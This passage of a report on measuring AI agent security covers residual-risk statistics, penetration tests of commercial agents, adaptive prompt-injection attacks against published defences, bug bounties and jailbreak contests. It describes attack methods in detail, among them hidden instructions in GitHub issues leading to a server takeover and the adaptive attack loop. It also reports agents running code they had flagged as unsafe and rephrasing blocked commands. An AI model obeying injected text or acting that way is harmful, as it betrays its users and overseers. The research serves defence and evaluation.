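A vendor might instead make the weaker claim that a control improves security. A trial could support this by showing better outcomes, but a trial that found no difference would not refute it. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks, and a backup control may likewise look useless for years. A trial may also find no difference because attackers are using an easier route for now, or because the attack is too rare to measure. If the attack hits one user in a million each year, the sample-size formula for two groups requires about 47 million user-years in each group to detect a control that halves the rate.

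Herley proposes naming in advance the conditions under which the control should make a visible difference. If a developer predicts that a classifier will halve unwanted deletions in unattended sessions over the next three months, a large enough trial can prove the prediction wrong. Security engineers can therefore benefit from trials even if they distrust failure rates. Their own tests can show that a safeguard is not enough, but to justify dropping one they need evidence that people fare no worse without it. Trials can supply this evidence for accidents, but for attacks, an equal result in both groups may mean only that nobody attacked.

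Herley argues that probabilistic models of attackers are still very useful in practice when they account for real attackers' limited knowledge and the resources they need to change methods.

### Proofs and their assumptions

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem of observation by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A proof covers every possible input, including the one in ten million. But Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, stress that a proof follows from its axioms, and that engineers have to observe a real machine to learn whether it satisfies them.

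According to Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof to show that seL4, a small operating-system core of 8,700 lines of code, keeps information confidential. Spectre appeared four years later. In this attack, a program infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do its work. The proof was correct but did not cover timing.

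According to Herley, a successful attack will reveal the error if engineers base such a proof on the wrong assumption that attackers cannot do something. But if engineers add a control because they wrongly assume that attackers can do something, nothing will ever reveal that the control was unnecessary.

Proofs suit some agent safeguards much better than others. "No program in this sandbox can open a network connection" is precise enough to prove, given assumptions about the operating system and the hardware. "No harmful command gets past this classifier" is too vague to prove, because harm depends on what the user wanted. Developers can replace the vague property with a precise one, such as "no command on this list will run", but Böhme warns that an attacker may then comply with it and still do the damage. For example, an agent that may not run the delete command could write a short script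 that deletes the files.

Böhme accepts that no method will catch every flaw and proposes a cycle in which researchers look for an attack that defeats a protected system, repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and start again. This makes good use of Herley's asymmetry, since each attack refutes a claim that the protection was sufficient. However, controls still pile up, because each round adds to them without removing any.

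### Estimating what a search has missed

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares software testing to a survey of wildlife. An ecologist who keeps catching new species of beetle knows the forest holds many more, while one who has caught every species found so far a dozen times has probably seen nearly all of them. Böhme applied this reasoning to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on millions of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Each route an input can take through the program's code counts as a species.

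The Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists and linguists also use, gives the chance that the next input will take a new route:

chance of something new ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of routes that exactly one input has taken. If any one of the n inputs had come last, it would have been a discovery only if no other input had taken the same route. That is true of f₁ of the n inputs, so f₁/n is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next input will be a discovery.

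Böhme's example is a fuzzing run on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours, the tool had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 routes had occurred only once, so the estimate was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and 95 routes had occurred only once, so the estimate fell to 8 in ten million. None of the inputs had crashed the program. If the tool can detect flaws, any undiscovered flaw must lie on an undiscovered route, so the estimate is a ceiling on the residual risk per input.

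If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give an even lower ceiling for crashes, about 2.4 in 100 million. Good–Turing is more useful once testers have found failures. Suppose a tool sends an agent 2,000 independently generated prompt injections, and 40 of them succeed through 12 different techniques, five of which appear only once. The chance that the next attempt succeeds through a new technique is about 5/2,000, or one in 400. This estimate covers only attacks the tool can generate, so if the tool writes only English emails, the estimate does not apply to instructions hidden in an image.

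*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, which Lee and Böhme presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, corrects the Good–Turing estimate. Testers often count small blocks of code rather than whole routes, and one input can reach hundreds of new blocks at once. In an invented example, after 99 inputs, four blocks have each been reached by only one input. The hundredth input enters a long, rarely used branch and raises the number of such blocks to 1,021. Good–Turing then gives a probability of 1,021/100, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such block. Three inputs did, so the estimate is 3%.

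On eight real programs, the corrected method's median error was about one-fifth of the old method's. In one run on the font software FreeType, the old method predicted that 425 inputs would produce discoveries in the next stretch of testing, the corrected method predicted 59, and the actual number was 58. Both methods still greatly overstate the risk of real bugs, since most of the new code that testing reaches is harmless. On four programs with known bugs, the corrected estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times too high. Overestimating the risk wastes testing time but does not make a program look safer than it is.

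The estimate can instead be too low when the search adapts to its results. Many fuzzers keep any input that reached new code and try variations on it, so the mix of inputs changes and the chance of hitting a particular flaw rises over time. Good–Turing assumes a fixed mix. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk in such a search, and that an engineer who trusted them might stop orders of magnitude too early. They proposed estimators to correct for this, but when Lee and Böhme tested one of these on the eight programs, it was still too low by a factor of at least 100 on all of them. Another was too high, typically by a factor of 10 to 100. The libjpeg-turbo figures also came from an adaptive fuzzer, so they may be too low.

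A skilled red team also learns. When an injection nearly works, the team changes the wording and tries again. Its log is therefore not a random sample of possible attacks, so dividing f₁ by n would probably underestimate the remaining risk.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

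1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. For a success rate of p per attempt, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, which is the rule of three in reverse. A safeguard that stopped 3,000 randomly chosen attacks could still have a failure rate of just under 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who drew another 3,000 attacks from the same pool would have a 95% chance of getting through. Locking an account after a few blocked attempts helps because it limits the number of attempts. An agent that keeps rephrasing a blocked command increases that number even when there is no attacker.

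The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If an attack always works against 1% of companies and never against the rest, 100 attempts against a randomly chosen company have a 1% chance of succeeding, not the 63% the formula gives. Repeating identical text also doesn't help against a classifier that always gives the same answer. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do much better than the formula predicts. Testers therefore have to measure repeated attempts directly, because the success rate of single attempts is not enough to predict how a persistent attacker will do.

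### What each method can establish

| Method | What it establishes | Main assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| n clean runs | A failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence | Independent runs from the same mix as future use | Rare inputs that an attacker could choose |
| Trial with two groups | The difference that the safeguard makes to the harm rate | Random assignment and enough harmful events, about 70 to detect a halving | Attackers who adapt later, and new versions of the agent |
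| Successful attack | That the safeguard can fail | Realistic test conditions | How often it fails in ordinary use, and how many other flaws exist |
| Failed attack | That these attempts did not work | A capable team with enough time | Flaws that a better or luckier team would find |
| Mathematical proof | That no input can violate a stated property | A real system that matches the model | Properties that nobody thought to state |
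| Good–Turing, f₁/n | The approximate chance that the next input reveals something new | A fixed mix of inputs | Anything the tool cannot generate, and searches that learn |
| Repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k | The chance of at least one success in k attempts | Independent attempts with equal chances | Attackers who learn, and targets that differ |

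## Penetration tests and attacks that adapt to the safeguard

Most published research on agent security concerns open-source software, because outsiders can seldom look inside a commercial product. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two exceptions, penetration tests that IBM Research carried out on proprietary agents in 2025.

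### IBM's tests of two commercial products

One product was an assistant for fixing bugs on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss problems with it in posts called issues. When a developer puts a special tag on an issue, agents read the issue and a copy of the code, find the bug and propose a fix for the developer to review. IBM's team had the assistant's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the system to attack. They asked what a stranger who can only open issues and the owner of a code repository could each do.

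A stranger could put a false error report in an issue, and the assistant often believed it even when it contradicted the code. A stranger could also hide instructions in an issue, using formatting that made them invisible on the page but left them in the raw text the assistant read. Those instructions could make the assistant run commands on its server. The developers had restricted it to a list of approved commands and banned some dangerous options, but two of the approved utilities had lesser-known features that can start any program. The testers used these features to take control of the server, where they could reach copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

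The other product was a platform on which customers build their own agents. Customers were allowed to run Python code there, so the testers looked for ways to reach beyond a customer's own agent. When they asked the model for code that would let an outside machine take control, the model flagged the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The container meant to isolate the code had unrestricted internet access and held security certificates. It also kept data from earlier sessions, which another customer might be able to read.

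The IBM team then asked the developers which safeguards they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's developers said that anyone who tags an issue consents to whatever the agent does next. Hidden text defeats this safeguard even if the person reads every visible word, so a trial of how carefully people review issues would have missed the flaw. The developers had also relied on their existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

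Eykholt and colleagues think that many of these flaws belong to classes long known from other systems. Incomplete lists of banned commands and poorly isolated servers, for example, are much older than agents. The agent made the flaws easier to reach, because a bug report in plain English could set off the whole chain. Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are in agents. In February 2026 the team also reviewed the code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It had more defences, including sandboxes, but its main session ran outside a sandbox by default, and its permission rules were complicated enough that users could misconfigure them.

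### How an adaptive attack works

IBM's testers changed their approach as they learned how each product worked. Researchers who propose defences against prompt injection have more often tested them on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapt to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the 12 are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get harmful material from the model, and the others are meant to stop prompt injection.

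The attacks all follow a loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. Suppose an attacker wants to write a calendar entry that makes an agent that reads it send an unwanted email. The attacker writes several versions, runs the agent on each and scores how close it came to sending the email. They then keep the most promising versions and use the results to write the next batch. If a filter blocked one version and passed another, the difference between them is a clue to what the filter looks for.

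Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, which differ mainly in how they produce the next batch:

- Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to find helpful changes of wording, so the attacker needs access to the model's weights.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that score well.
- Search methods ask an AI model to rewrite the best earlier attempts.
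- Human attackers read the agent's responses and rely on their own ingenuity.

For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best, so the results do not rank the defences.

Prompting defences add text that reminds the model whose instructions to follow. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate the user's instructions from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Static attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence is to retrain the model on examples of attacks. Against one such model, MetaSecAlign, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. Detectors, which screen text for signs of an attack, did little better. The search evaded three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and the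 fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

The MELON defence depends on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, because those calls must have come from the outside text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any description of the defence. Given a full description, it found instructions that applied only when the user's request was present, and its success rate rose to 95%.

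The results depend on the model behind the agent, which complicates the contrast between 1% and 95%. The next table gives results from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated workplaces, travel sites and bank accounts for testing agents.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | User tasks completed with Gemini |
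|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The 1% came from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced even the static attack's success rate, from 30% to 28%. On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never worked, with or without a defence, so a static test could not have distinguished a good defence from a useless one. The adaptive search did find differences there, and Spotlighting appears to have helped. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but did not test this. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini, but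 it prevented the agent from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise complete.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people because it counts a success by anyone who tried a scenario, but only a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two were less successful than the search.

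The share of contest submissions that succeed is a poor guide to how often a safeguard fails, because it also depends on who enters and how many hopeless attempts they submit. On four of the six models that people attacked both with and without Spotlighting, a larger share succeeded with the defence in place, but Spotlighting may not have made those models weaker. Nasr and colleagues think the most evaluators can do for a defence is to try hard to break it and fail, which is consistent with Herley's asymmetry.

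### How much difference adaptation makes

Later experiments have tried to measure the gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most successful attack of each type against each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

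These figures probably overstate the effect of adaptation. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but to save computing time they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Static attacks would probably also have done better on those 40 cases. Running both kinds of attack on the same cases would separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of case selection.

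The gap also depends on how good the fixed attack is. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that browse websites. Their attacks were ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a session-expiry notice, whose button led to a malicious page or download. Some agents saw only screenshots, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. With up to ten rounds of adaptation, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against each type, averaged over 10 defence configurations for the screenshot agents and 11 for the others.

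Most of those defences were already failing against the fixed pop-ups, which succeeded about 90% of the time against agents with no defence. Adaptation mattered where a defence had seemed to work. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious patterns in screenshots, held the success rate of fixed pop-ups to 15.9% on the agents that received the list, but adapted pop-ups succeeded 80.6% of the time. The researchers retrained a detector on their own pop-ups, and it stopped every fixed attack but raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups. Both the agents and the attacker ran on a small open model, so the rates may not apply to the best commercial agents.

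A short test can be misleading even if the attacker adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) used an automated attacker that tried to extract three secrets, such as a database access code, from a model's hidden instructions. The attacker wrote ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds, and the study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. The sandwich defence, which puts security rules both before and after the other instructions, leaked only a fragment of the instructions in the first 25 rounds, but nearly all of them in round 277. By the rule of three, 250 attacks without a leaked secret show only that the leak rate is probably below about 1.2% per attack, so the first 25 rounds would be weak evidence even if the attacker did not learn.

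Only the two configurations with output filtering leaked nothing. Output filtering is ordinary application code that blocks any model response containing text from the hidden instructions. These configurations survived 15,000 attacks in a further stress test.

The perfect score follows almost directly from the design of the test. The filter blocked exact copies of the hidden text, and the scoring program counted only exact copies as leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have got past both by encoding a secret. When they combined all the other defences without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the low severity scores mean that no secret got out. The filter is still a sensible safeguard, since no wording in an attack can make it ignore a match. But the experiment measured leaked text, not harmful actions by agents, and several of the researchers work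 for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

### Safeguards outside the model

Output filtering is one of the safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgment. For agents, such a safeguard is usually a program that checks each tool call against a policy. If the policy for a task allows the agent to read emails but not to send them, the program blocks sending, whatever the agent has read. In a related design, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left this design out of their tests because their attacks could not have worked in most of the scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

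Researchers had tested these safeguards mostly with static attacks, the method that had made the 12 broken defences look strong. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, proposed a protocol for testing them properly. The attacker should know the policy and try several approaches:

- optimising the wording of an injection against the safeguard as installed;
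- disguising where a piece of text came from, if the safeguard relies on labels of origin;
- persuading the user to approve the harmful action;
- looking for indirect leaks, such as information that an error message reveals.

The testers should then report the attack success rate, how many user tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computing the safeguard needs.

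The first run tested one safeguard, Progent, with a simpler attack than the protocol calls for. In Progent, an AI model writes rules for each task and may loosen them as the task proceeds, and a conventional program enforces them. Narisetty and colleagues attacked the rule-writing model by describing the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already approved.

| Condition | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
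|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack may have been weak. It did worse than the standard attack, perhaps because its polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. The agent ran on a small model, and in one of the three simulated settings no attack worked even without a defence. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle.

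*guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such safeguards check, describes this as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. But Progent's developers had already tried adaptive attacks on it, with success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) also used an automated search to attack ten defences, including Progent. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, five of the ten had stopped nearly all the static attacks, and the search weakened all of those five except Progent.

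*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, adapted Progent and a similar design, CaMeL, to agents that run shell commands, with less favourable results. In nine of ten comparisons, it could not distinguish the attack success rate from that of an undefended agent. The adaptations may have lost some of what makes the originals work. Still, the result suggests that a safeguard that works in simulated banking may not protect a coding agent, where a single permitted command can do many different things.

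### One attempt and many

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes a test of attacks developed for a particular model. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AgentDojo to test an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injection. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed attacks for this model on a random subset of tasks and tried them on other tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Because the two sets of tasks were separate, the rise cannot come from fitting the attack to particular tasks.

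For five harmful goals, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. The formula for independent attempts would put success after 25 attempts at well over 99.9%:

1 − (1 − 0.57)^25 ≈ 0.9999999993

The formula fails because the goals were not equally easy. For example, if one goal in five could never be achieved and each attempt at the others succeeded 71% of the time, the average success rate would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25.

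Results for a later model follow a similar pattern. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, so a developer who used it would be too pessimistic about this model.

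### From success rates to expected harm

To predict losses, a company needs to know the attack success rate, how many attacks it will face, and what each successful attack will cost. None of these experiments counted real attacks. The number matters because an agent that fails against 80% of attacks but faces one a year will suffer fewer breaches than an agent that fails against 1% and faces 10,000 a year.

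Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. The five goals in CAISI's test ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average over these goals gives the email and the ransom equal weight. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each goal separately, and it singles out running a malicious program as both easy to achieve and dangerous.

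The success rate depends on what users ask for. Ma and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said than when the user named a specific action. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests would underestimate the danger to people who give agents open-ended instructions, so the choice of tasks is another reference-class problem.

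None of the tests measured accidental failures. Most of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study detect hostile text or instruct the model to ignore it, but the PocketOS case involved no hostile text, so spotlighting would have had nothing to separate from the developer's request. A policy that forbids the agent to delete production data might have prevented the loss, because it applies whatever the agent's reason. But Progent's results cover only goals that an attacker chose, so they don't show what share of accidental failures it would stop.

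### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, for some defences, a description of how the defence worked. They wanted to know whether each defence works, rather than how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day of computing on ordinary hardware does not offer real security. This is their answer to a developer who might object that few criminals would put that much effort into attacking one company's coding agent.

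That answer will not satisfy a company with a limited budget, which has to consider how much effort an attack takes. A better reply is that many of the attacks took little effort. When the search in Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. Zhang and colleagues allowed only ten rounds. Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know which defence is in place and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Even this attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini from 0% to 28%.

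An attacker also needs somewhere to practise. IBM's testers pointed out that anyone could install the GitHub assistant on their own repository and refine an injection there before using it on a more valuable target. An agent that a company built for its own staff would be harder to practise on. But attacks developed on one target often work on others. CAISI's attacks, written for simulated office work, also succeeded in the other three AgentDojo settings. The web pages that Zhang and colleagues had adapted to one model deceived agents running two other models more than 80% of the time on average.

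The objection is partly right, because weaker attackers achieve less. PIGuard stopped most of the attacks from Ma and colleagues' search, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. A company that expects mainly opportunistic attackers may reasonably install a detector if it can tolerate the lost tasks.

The strongest available attacker also changes over time. By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models resisted more than 99% of the attacks that testers reused from a public contest. But reusing old attacks is close to a static test. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built an attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes and compare their best attempts. In 100 simulated scenarios, this attacker tried to make a target agent take an unrelated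 but usually harmless action. It succeeded reliably, even against models that had done well on public benchmarks, and did better when its agents ran on more capable models.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the deployed product may be harder to attack. Still, a model that had passed one team's test failed another team's within the same season. A developer who reports that a safeguard passed a test should therefore state which model carried out the attack, what information it was given about the safeguard and how many attempts it had, so that a buyer can judge when the result is out of date.

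## Bug bounties and public attack contests

A bug bounty lets anyone who thinks the reward is worth the work attack the system, whereas IBM chose its own testers and the researchers who broke published defences built their own attackers. An unclaimed reward is a rough measure of how hard the system is to break.

### The price of a flaw

Suppose a company offers a bounty on the action classifier that guards its coding agent. It publishes a reward and a scope, such as any text in a code repository that leads the agent to run a command the user did not ask for. Staff triage each report by checking whether the attack works, whether it repeats an earlier report and how much damage it could do. The company pays the first person to report each flaw and then repairs the flaw. Without the repair, people who found the same flaw later would have no reason to report it because they would earn nothing,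 so a lack of new reports would not mean that the flaw was gone.

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the cost to break a system as the least that anyone should expect to spend on finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. If the owner pays for every distinct flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop, nobody believes they can find another for less than the reward, so the reward is a lower bound on the cost to break. The price of a single working attack is an upper bound, because a criminal could have bought it from the same seller at the same price. Schechter wanted companies to measure the lower bound for their own product and the upper bound for a competitor's, and to advertise the difference.

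A fixed reward can waste money because the owner pays the full price even for flaws that somebody would have found for much less. Schechter therefore suggested starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for a better price, but another tester may report it first. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) gives an invented example in which the reward starts at $100, rises steadily and drops back to $100 after each claim. The company releases the product when the reward has reached $436 after 14 days without a report.

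The price has to be compared with what an attacker could gain. Schechter suggested that a system which costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100, as long as the attacker can't reuse the attack ten or more times. Ozment adds up the value of everything the product protects across all its customers, which is a demanding standard for agents. An unclaimed reward of $30,000 might reassure one company with $30,000 at stake, but a prompt injection that steals $100 from each of 1,000 companies brings in $100,000.

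### When nobody reports a flaw

The absence of reports is informative only if the people who could find a flaw would report it to the owner. They won't if a criminal pays more, or if they can earn more by using the flaw themselves. Schechter argued that anyone who bought a flaw for less than the reward could resell it to the owner at a profit, if the owner accepted anonymous reports. This argument works for a dealer, but a thief who plans to use the flaw doesn't want it fixed.

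The theory also assumes that capable people looked. Suppose a flaw would take $5,000 of work to find and the reward is $30,000. If searchers think there is only a one-in-ten chance that a flaw exists, the search is worth $3,000 to them on average, which is less than the work would cost, so nobody starts. The reward goes unclaimed even though the flaw could be found for a sixth of the reward. If the owner publishes only the reward, and not how many people searched or for how many hours, customers cannot tell whether the system is hard to break or nobody tried.

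An engineer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary code, but a model retrained against one prompt injection may remain vulnerable to the same attack in different words. For this reason, OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bounty when it started the program in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that these issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". If the repairs don't last, the reports may never stop, and Schechter's method gives no lower bound.

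### What current programmes pay for

OpenAI now pays for some of these flaws through a separate safety bounty, opened in March 2026, that covers hijacked agents (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, the attacker's text must make the agent take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information at least half the time. The threshold reduces the number of flukes triage staff must review, but it also excludes dangerous attacks. If an injection works one time in five and 1,000 agents read it, about 200 of them will be hijacked.

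OpenAI's bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, though the company runs private campaigns for some of them. The programme accepts other harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material, so a report of an agent deleting a database by mistake might qualify. OpenAI would then pay for proof that the accident can happen, but the proof would not show how often it does.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its older security bounty. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a core product, such as the coding agent Codex, can earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI had already raised its top award from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase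 in bug bounty reward*). By Schechter's logic, the higher rewards will be evidence of security only once reports at those rewards have stopped coming in.

The safety bounty pays much less. Quinn put its maximum reward for flaws in agents at $7,500 when it opened. OpenAI may move reports between the two programmes, but an unclaimed $172,000 reward for a break-in would still be weak evidence of the price of a prompt injection.

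A contest has a fixed prize fund and a closing date, and its targets are often simulations. In October 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Contestants attacked agents with prompt injections, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until early November. Such a contest can compare models fairly if the same people attack each one under the same rules. It is less useful for estimating the cost to break, because contestants compete for shares of a fund and no one pays a set price per flaw.

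Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. In the first contest, in September 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill. A drop in successful attacks could therefore mean better models or fewer capable attackers. Gray Swan now runs beginners' challenges to train more attackers.

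Sellers of safeguards also use prizes to attract attention. In November 2026 a security company offered $10,000 to anyone who could hack its tool for protecting AI agents (Cawley, 2026, *This security company is offering $10,000*). An advertised prize is marketing unless the terms fix the configuration under attack, allow contestants enough attempts, name an independent judge and commit the company to publishing failures. Even with good terms, an unclaimed prize would support a lower bound of only $10,000 on the cost of breaking the tool, which is small for a product meant to protect many businesses.

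### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Constitutional classifiers went through a long private search for jailbreaks and then a public one within a few months. These AI models read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and forbid. They are meant to stop jailbreaks rather than attacks on agents.

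The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first search, and Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), covers both searches.

| | Private search | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
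| Length | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8, all about chemical weapons |
| Largest advertised prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

In the private search, nobody got answers to more than six of the ten questions at the level of detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a programming error that let a little text through after a classifier had triggered. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers, but a customer would have, because an attacker can use a fault in the surrounding software just as well as a mistake by the model.

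No entrant got through all eight questions in the first five days of the public demonstration. Four did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

The private search was less reassuring than its size suggests. If every hour had the same chance of success, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would put the rate below one per 1,000 hours, by the rule of three. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour search would find none 44% of the time. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of the effort was 4,720 hours, and a search of that length would still find none 28% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible, even before allowing for the differences between the tests.

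Those differences were considerable. The prototype in the private search had refused too many harmless questions to be practical, and Anthropic had since developed a less restrictive version. In the demonstration, entrants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough. A real attacker could learn this only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live product it could investigate users who kept setting them off.

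The null result was still good evidence that finding a universal jailbreak of the prototype took a lot of work, probably more than a few hundred hours for the people who took part, though it was not evidence that none existed. The demonstration also set an upper bound on the price of a universal jailbreak, since someone handed one over for $20,000. But Schechter's upper bound assumes that the seller would deal with anyone, and people who enjoy a public contest might refuse to sell help with chemical weapons at any price.

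Anthropic continued to pay for attacks, with top bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the safeguard by the number of serious flaws per thousand queries. A flaw counted as serious if one attack method got the model to answer more than five of eight questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

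| Version | Serious flaws | Queries | Flaws per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads answers together with questions | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

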